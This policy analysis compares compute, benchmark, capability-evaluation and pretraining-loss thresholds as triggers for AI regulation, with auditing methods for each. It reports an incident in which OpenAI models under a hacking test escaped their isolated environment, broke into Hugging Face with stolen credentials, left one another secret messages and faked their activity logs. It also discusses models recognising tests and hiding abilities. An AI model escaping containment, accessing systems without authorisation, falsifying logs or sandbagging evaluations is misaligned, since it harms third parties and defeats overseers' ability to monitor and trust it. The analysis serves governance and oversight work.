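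McCandlish's figures, published four days later, weaken the comparison with leading models. If some frontier models used less than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than a factor of ten below them. A law with a threshold at or near 10²⁷ would miss most of what Anthropic released in 2026. Both figures can be accurate, because some developers may well use 10²⁷ operations to train models comparable to ones that others train with a tenth as much. In that case, no single compute threshold suits all frontier developers, and legislators have to choose between leaving out efficient developers and covering less efficient developers' minor models.

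Sacks's concern about small firms is stronger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and a well-funded startup could afford a run of 10²⁵ operations. Such runs get cheaper every year, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of up to 306 models implies that many companies besides today's leaders could exceed that threshold by 2028. A revenue test could protect most of them. California already reserves its most demanding duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and McCandlish presents the 10²⁵ proposal as one for large developers. But a revenue test would also exempt a small company with a very capable model. Legislators could limit the exemption to expensive duties, such as outside audits, and still require every developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, which costs little.

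Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help for only a limited time. If the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold cut offsets roughly 27 months of progress. The lower threshold would also still miss some capable models. DeepSeek's R1, at about a third of the proposed threshold, was among the strongest reasoning models when it was released. A lower threshold would work only if someone had the power to keep lowering it, or to designate particular models below it, as the Commission can.

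### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and at least one other was more capable and unreleased.

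OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED attributes this to the law's definition of a reportable incident, which requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to its exclusion of safety evaluations, while McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied solely on the 10²⁶-operation training-compute threshold, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

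SB 53 requires a report only if the model is above the training-compute threshold and the event is one of four kinds of critical safety incident. The table shows how these conditions apply to the breach.

| Condition in SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Unclear, since leading developers usually keep the figure secret |
| *And one of these four:* | |
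| Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm near that scale |
| The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
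| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

The definition of harm is the best-supported explanation, because it rules out the first three kinds of incident regardless of the models' training compute. Consistent with this, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

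SB 53's exclusion of evaluations is a weaker explanation than KQED's account suggests. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside the kind of evaluation the law exempts. The state would still have to accept that it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Officials and OpenAI could reasonably disagree about that, and SB 53 includes no measure for deciding it.

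McCandlish's explanation depends on how much compute the models' training used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The compute threshold was enough on its own to remove the duty to report if training took less than 10²⁶ operations, but it played no part if training took more. It is also unclear whether the unreleased model counted as a frontier model, because SB 53 defines the term by the compute used in training, and a model partway through training may not have reached its developer's planned total.

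Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore probably not have made the breach reportable, because the harm would still have been too small and the deception clause still open to argument. Replacing compute with pretraining loss would not have made it reportable either. Widening the definition of an incident to include unauthorised access to another company's systems would have, if the models were above the threshold. Both the threshold and the definition need attention, but the definition comes first.

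The compute threshold may matter more for Anthropic's incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' infrastructure, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so some of these cases could have involved models for which California requires no incident reports, however serious the harm.

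California's review of its own law, published in November, recommends wider incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). If legislators apply the baseline standards to every company, they will rely less on a compute threshold to decide who has to follow any rules, but they will still need some measure to decide which models justify the cost of independent testing.

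## Benchmarks and capability evaluations as triggers

A rule can base its trigger on what a model can do, using a score on one public benchmark, a value on an index that combines many benchmarks, or a dangerous ability that experts have to look for. Scores and index values are harder to dispute. A dangerous ability is more closely tied to the harm, but somebody has to judge whether the model has it.

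### Scores on public benchmarks

Magic, a start-up working on AI programmers, used a public coding test as a trigger in its 2024 policy, one of the twelve that METR lists in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a regularly refreshed set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. This threshold was close to the frontier of the time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 48.8 percent of the problems from April and May 2024. A coding score reveals little about weapons, but Magic could argue that its models added little danger as long as they were weaker than ones the public already used.

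METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, applies the same reasoning to several tests. For general capability, it uses ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval and leaves blanks for the company to fill in with scores below the best of early 2024. It also sets thresholds on tests more closely related to dangerous abilities, such as questions about laboratory protocols. A model no longer counts as "pre-frontier" if it reaches any one of these scores or has had special training on chemical or biological data. The company must then test it more intensively for dangerous abilities and, if it finds them, add safeguards or halt development.

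Requiring a model to stay below the threshold on every benchmark guards against missing models with uneven abilities. OpenAI built o1-mini for mathematics and programming, and it scored only 7.6 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where GPT-4o scored 39.0 percent. A rule based on SimpleQA alone would have missed it. However, using more benchmarks also produces more false alarms. If a model belongs below all eight thresholds but has a 5 percent chance of crossing each by luck, it will cross at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent, assuming the errors are independent. That rate is tolerable when a false alarm leads to more testing, but much less so when it leads to a halt.

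### An index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each AI model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and picks the values for which

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

best matches the published results. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that other models link those tests.

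*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) proposed a trigger on this scale, under which AI companies would commit to spending a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more after that. The figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

ptd derives the 205-point threshold by comparing the damage from an AI attack with that from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, which cost about $700 billion. ptd considers the most damaging AI attack so far to be a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169 points. ptd assumes that danger doubles every five points, because the length of task that AI agents could complete used to double with each five-point rise. Chernobyl's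 damage was about seven to eight doublings greater than the hack's, which corresponds to 34 to 39 points and gives a threshold between 203 and 208.

ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the threshold depends on it. If danger doubled every four points, the same sum would give about 196 to 201, and if it doubled every six, about 210 to 216. One hack and one reactor accident are also very little to build on. ptd's main aim, though, is to get companies to accept some concrete commitment as a precedent for stricter ones. The timing is tight even so: a forecasting model that ptd cites puts AI that outperforms top human experts at 210 points.

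Capability scores also have measurement error. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If danger doubles every five points, a model at the top of that interval is 2.6 times as dangerous as one at the bottom. A rule would have to specify whether to use the central estimate or the upper end. Because the index measures general ability, a model with unusual skill in virology could also have the same score as a model with none.

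### Judging a dangerous ability

Most company frameworks name a capability and leave the company's own experts to decide whether a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a compromise between measuring compute and estimating risk. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such record, so companies use capability as an indirect sign of risk.

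The thresholds for help with weapons, in the versions that the three leading companies used in 2025, were roughly these:

| Company | Ability that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly assisting people with basic science training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI | Giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
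| Google DeepMind | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Stronger security and limits on deployment |

All three companies also had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them for hacking. No test score corresponds to "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", so each company picks tests that stand in for the dangerous task, and experts weigh the results. The company deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is also the one that wants to release it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

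### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to make such a judgement from unclear results. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), if a model reached the weapons threshold. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains, the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so unclear results were a reason to act.

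Anthropic judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold that the baseline ASL-2 protections were sufficient. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected a later model to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

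Anthropic then compared Claude Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Opus 4 also used tools better and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. The model's system card describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

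None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. The company could rule out the need for ASL-4 protections, but not for ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and continued testing.

Anthropic added classifiers to guard against misuse. These are separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger lay in help with long projects, which takes many exchanges, so Anthropic did not aim to block single, widely available facts. It also monitored use after the fact, rewarded people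 for reporting jailbreaks and exempted vetted scientific users.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights from theft. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, which makes it hard to copy the weights unnoticed because the files are so large. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

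This was a sensible way to handle doubt, and it was practical because Anthropic had started on the safeguards early. A company without safeguards ready would have faced a long delay and been strongly tempted to read the same results as reassuring. As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, such policies were voluntary. The policy also contained no number that an outsider could have used to show that the company acted too late.

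The tests showed which danger had grown, so Anthropic could aim its classifiers at biology without restricting ordinary programming help. A rise in compute or a fall in average loss would have given the company no reason to choose one safeguard over another.

### Gains that loss does not register

Testers examine the finished model, so their results include whatever reinforcement learning has added. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, assembled for OpenAI's models. The losses come from OpenAI and the scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

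| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. At five points per doubling of task length, 22 points would correspond to tasks about 21 times as long. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored below both o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

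The index may overstate how much these models improved in general. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

### Benchmarks fill up

A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Under the index's formula, a model at 140 points should score 27 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, and a model at 170 should score 88 percent. But an increase from 190 to 200 points raises the expected score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored less than four percentage points above its base model on MMLU, despite being far better at mathematics.

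METR's time horizon is an attempt to avoid a maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. This length has no upper limit in principle, but in practice the task collection limits what can be measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less.

Suppose a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 77 percent of eight-hour tasks. With only 20 such tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 9 percentage points. Success rates one standard error lower and higher would imply horizons of 17 and 51 hours. Small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the estimated horizon because the tasks are too easy for the model.

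Real estimates have this problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously more capable. The measure shows a trend over several years, but a trigger has to rank models released a few months apart, which the measure often cannot do.

Evaluators can respond by writing harder tasks. Early in 2026, a METR staff member predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to write software tasks hard enough to last the year. They had done better than that by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities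 "are getting harder to measure".

One difficulty is that models' remaining weaknesses lie in work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tests still separate models from experts, so they are far from saturated. But because they measure judgement, their results take longer to obtain than those of automated code tests and are easier to dispute, as would be any legal threshold based on them.

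### Results depend on the tester's effort

A test shows only what a model did for one group of testers. Before testers conclude that a model cannot do a task, METR's template therefore requires them to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make. That could mean fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks, giving it the most useful tools or running several copies as a team.

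Published scores often fall short of that standard. The template lists a score of 73.1 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 79 percent for human experts. OpenAI raised the model's score somewhat by taking the most common of 32 answers to each question. But the score is for the model after safety training, which can make a model refuse questions it could answer. Someone who stole the model and removed the refusals might get better performance from it.

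Outside testers can also be limited by their access to a model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had received only shallow access. Users with more time and later techniques might therefore find dangerous abilities that the institute had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let external testers turn its safety filters down or off.

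Pretraining loss avoids this problem. A model predicts the next token without any elicitation, so the loss a developer measures on a fixed text doesn't depend on how skilled its staff are.

### Dangers nobody tests for

A list of named abilities covers only those its writers thought of. METR's template allows additions, and companies do revise their lists, but someone has to notice a danger before it can be added. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative capabilities when loss on the company's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

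Even a test on the right subject can miss important risks. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in July 2026 when its models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum says that capability thresholds alone may also miss how people will build a model into larger systems after release. A general index is less likely to have such gaps, because many unforeseen abilities would probably come with higher scores on other tests. It would show that something had changed, but it would not identify the danger.

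### Late results

The best evaluations take time, and Anthropic released Opus 4 before it had finished assessing the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a model's release, and that METR may skip some models because its capacity is limited. A law that depended on such a measurement would need to specify what a developer may do while waiting for it.

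Changing the test causes another delay, since somebody has to retest older models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to matter. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a threshold written for the old tasks applied to scores on the new ones.

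### Models that recognise a test

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the people in the study and 50 percent for guessing. Later in 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure excludes any cases where the model recognized a test but didn't say so.

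A model can recognise a test without hiding an ability. The 2025 study had models sort transcripts and did not show that they scored lower when they knew they were being tested. Recognising a test is likely to affect results more in tests of conduct, such as whether a model lies, than in tests of skill. A high score on fresh problems remains good evidence of ability, because recognising a test does not let a model solve problems beyond its ability.

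Low scores are less reassuring if models may hide their abilities. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and its test detects the ability 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A negative result lowers the chance to 1.1 percent. If a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the test detects it only 45 percent of the time, and a negative result lowers the chance only to 5.8 percent. Hiding is therefore a bigger problem for a rule that lifts safeguards after a negative result than for one that adds them after a positive result. Anthropic's requirement to show that a model is well below the threshold depends on negative results. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as loss falls, so the problem may be worst for the models that most need testing.

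### What loss measures better and what it cannot replace

Pretraining loss can still measure improvement after benchmarks saturate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one held-out set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI could use the same text for the whole period, without writing new tasks or hiring people for comparison. Improvements get smaller as loss nears its floor, but a developer can still measure them by averaging over more text.

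Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the held-out collection is small, and that the loss figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would hardly have fired in that period, even though reasoning models arrived during it.

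The numbers also do not show what a given loss means for safety. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a model's general strength does not tell us which dangerous capabilities it has. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. A regulator who wanted extra biosecurity at a loss of 0.70 would first need biology evaluations of models near that value.

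## How each measure can be manipulated and checked

Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss of about 0.70, measured on OpenAI's own held-out code. If a law attached duties to that number, OpenAI would choose the text used for the measurement, the version of the model and the unit. Compute totals and evaluation results depend on other choices by the developer. Whoever writes the rule has to settle these choices in advance or let somebody check them, because the company that makes them also has to carry out the duties.

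### Choices under a loss rule

A loss trigger fires when loss falls below a threshold, so a company that wants to avoid it has to make its model look worse. It could do that by training a worse model, but at Chinchilla's scale, raising the loss on all text by 0.05 nats is equivalent to giving up more than two thirds of the training compute. Few companies would do that to postpone a round of tests.

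Raising loss on the reference text alone reduces the model's usefulness far less. Models of the same size and design can differ in loss on the Pile by more than a nat, depending on whether they trained on it. A developer that knew the reference text could therefore keep similar documents out of its training data. Its reported loss would then stay high even as the model improved at most of what customers pay for. Training on leaked reference text is less serious, because it lowers the loss and sets off the trigger early. Such a false alarm wastes money but does not leave a dangerous model untested.

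Loss usually falls towards the end of pretraining and can rise again during reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore understate its model's capability by reporting an accurate loss from a checkpoint before the fall or after the rise. It could also dispute whether mid-training counts as part of pretraining. A rule could avoid most of these problems by using the lowest loss of any checkpoint in the model's history. It should also measure loss in bits per byte, so that switching tokenizers does not change the number.

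### Choices under a compute rule

A law based on compute must specify which operations count toward which model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute that the law counts.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Performance rises about 2 percent once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute |
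| Model reuse | Has a new model learn from an existing one | Saves up to about nine tenths of the training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | Saves 20 to 76 percent of the training compute |
| More computation per answer | Lets the finished model work longer on each request | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute |

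At the top of the range of savings, using expansion instead of training from scratch would cut a model's training compute from 4 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. These figures are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

One proposal is to count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, and to allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold when one model (the student) learns from another (the teacher). The EU and California already count later training, which covers most fine-tuning, but they don't count the compute used to train a teacher model. A tenfold allowance would cover capable students of strong teachers, but it would also treat a weak student trained with 10²⁴ operations as if it had used 10²⁵.

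A developer can also divide its work among suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have looked to cloud providers like 58 separate jobs. Even an honest company may struggle to say what counts as one model if it refines the same model for years or sells several models as a single system.

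### Choices under an evaluation rule

Evaluations give developers the most freedom to influence the result, because it depends on the tests and on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5 percent of attempts, testers who allow one attempt will report 5 percent, and testers who allow a hundred and count any success will report 99 percent. Both results are accurate, but only the second would cross a 50 percent threshold.

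Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company picked. Using different measures would also help detect a model trained by its developer to fail a known test, though some models can recognise unfamiliar tests too.

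### Drift and deliberate avoidance

Most changes in these numbers have ordinary causes. A company may add code to its training data because customers want a model that is better at programming, distil a small model to save money, or switch to automated tests because it releases models more often. Each of these changes can delay a trigger for just as long as if the company had intended the delay.

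A rule can deal with drift without requiring the regulator to judge motives. Whenever a developer changes its tokenizer, data or scoring method, it could also score its previous model by the new procedure, so that the regulator can see how much the change in procedure altered the result. This takes hours for loss and can take weeks for evaluations. For compute, it means recounting old runs by the new definition.

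Deliberate avoidance calls for checks and penalties. One sign of it in a loss report would be a model that predicts the official text much worse than similar text its developer had not seen. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish reports on how they use their compute through a channel where false statements are punished, starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires and moving to financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect executives would then investigate their own companies more carefully to avoid signing anything untrue. They also note that companies can distort such reports without explicit deception, for example by classifying doubtful cases in their own favor.

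### Checking a reported loss

An auditor could check a developer's loss figure in this order:

1. The developer computes a hash of the checkpoint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and gives it to the auditor.
2. The auditor chooses a reference text that the developer has not seen.
3. The developer or the auditor runs the model on the text and records the probability it gave to each correct token.
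4. The auditor calculates the loss by a fixed procedure.
5. The auditor confirms that the checkpoint is the one behind the model that the company uses or sells.

Calculating the loss takes little compute. Running a model with 300 billion active parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of what it takes to train that model on 30 trillion tokens. The auditor needs either the model or its output probabilities. An ordinary chat interface provides neither, because it returns only text. If the developer runs the model and provides the probabilities, the auditor also has to be able to repeat part of the run, because otherwise the developer could send probabilities from a weaker model.

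The scoring procedure must specify how much earlier text the model is given and how its raw outputs are converted to probabilities. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.80 and one alternative 0.20, the loss is 0.22 nats. Flattening the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33 raises the loss to about 0.41, although the model still ranks the same word first and is no less capable. An auditor can guard against this by trying several degrees of flattening and sharpening and using the lowest resulting loss.

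Signed records can help with the last step. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that ties claims about a model's data, code and training run to the exact file, so that nobody can attach them to a different model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) comes closer to a loss record. Its training ledger stores the model's scores on validation data at each checkpoint, along with a cryptographic commitment to the parameters, so later changes to any entry can be detected. But a score could already be false when it is entered, so an auditor still has to recompute the loss at some checkpoints.

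Even a perfect check of a model's loss covers only the checkpoint that the developer presents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between confirming that declared work is what the developer says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared work. Measuring loss helps only with the first task. Ruling out a better model that the developer has not mentioned requires accounting for the chips that could have trained it, so a loss rule needs some of the same checks as a compute rule.

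### Secret reference texts

The auditor has to keep the reference text secret until the developer can no longer change the model, because later tests could not reliably show whether the developer had adapted its training to the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) summarises research showing that statistical tests can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a particular record was in a large model's training data. Showing that a developer had deliberately left out similar text would be harder still.

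The order of the steps above achieves this, because once the auditor holds the hash, the developer cannot substitute another checkpoint without detection. The auditor can then use text that people wrote after that date, such as court rulings or news reports, and publish it afterwards so that others can repeat the measurement. A developer might still guess what kind of text is coming, so the auditor should vary the subjects.

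Fresh text makes it harder to compare models tested at different times, because this year's documents may be easier to predict than last year's. Running an older model on the new text too and comparing the two models' losses corrects for this, and also makes the measurement much more precise. Suppose average loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. With 1,000 documents, the standard error for one model is 0.013 nats, which is too large for a rule that depends on hundredths of a nat. The same documents tend to be hard for both models, so the difference between their losses might have a standard deviation of only 0.05 nats, which would give a standard error of 0.0016 nats.

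Secret texts are harder to supply when the subject is dangerous. An auditor can collect new court rulings every month, but a narrow area of virology may have few new papers, and it may be unwise to give them to every developer. The auditor might have to reuse the same collection many times. The model would then have to run on computers that the developer cannot observe, to keep the texts secret, and the developer would have to trust the auditor with its weights.

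### Checking training records

An auditor can ask for the records of a model's training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a way to verify them. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Hardware adds small random differences that make an exact match impossible, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, which a forger can exploit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some of the recorded data with other data that produces almost the same model updates.

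*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme that makes forgery harder. The training data determines the random starting point and the order in which the data is used. Changing a single bit of the data would change the whole order, so a forger cannot design data to steer the model towards a result chosen beforehand.

They also found a cheap test that uses loss. Models predict text slightly better just after training on it, so for a passage d and a checkpoint W they calculate

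M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the passage's recorded place in training. If M does not jump, the model probably did not train on that passage at that point. On a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues forged a series of checkpoints by blending two real ones. They could choose blends that left no irregularity in the validation loss, but the forgery was still detectable because the jumps in M were missing. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a training run happened as its developer describes.

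The test cannot reveal extra data that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier does not know which passages to try. The verifier can detect such data by repeating part of the training. The main model in the study had 18 segments between checkpoints, so repeating three of them would take a sixth of the original compute. If nine segments contained extra data, three random choices would hit at least one of them 90 percent of the time. If only one did, the chance would be 17 percent. Large additions cause an unusual jump in the parameters, which the verifier can use to choose which segments to repeat, but the method often misses modest additions to a few segments. This limits its use for detecting added data on biology or hacking, where a small amount of text might matter a great deal.

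That model had 124 million parameters, and the largest one in the study had a billion. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the data do not exist until the model produces them. It also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and weights.

*SciCheck* (2026) gives error rates for a similar check on small networks. The check rejected no honest runs for two types of network and 4.4 percent for a third. Its scores for the first two types imply that it missed roughly 5 to 7 percent of the manipulated runs. When the verifier trained its own comparison model for a different length of time, the check rejected 8.9 percent of honest runs for one type, up from zero. A regulator could not fine a company on such evidence alone, but could use it to decide where to look more closely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the cost of these methods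 for large models and their resistance to cheating as unsolved, and Ansari still rated them as needing research in April 2026.

### Checking a compute total

An auditor can estimate training compute from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice, and it is usually the least certain of the four. Ten thousand A100 chips running for 90 days would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations at full rated speed, 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent utilisation and 7 × 10²⁴ at 30 percent. The European threshold lies between the last two figures, so an auditor could not tell from chip-hours alone whether the law applied. Training logs give the number of parameters and tokens, from which the auditor can calculate a second estimate with the 6ND formula. If the two estimates disagree, the company has to explain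 what the chips were used for the rest of the time.

Cloud providers already hold much of this information because they bill for it. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), includes the amount of compute among the features of AI development that outsiders can verify now or soon. Yet Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical check. Ansari also rated how ready various checks are:

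| Check | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Usable now | Miss chips that a company owns, and work split among providers |
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |
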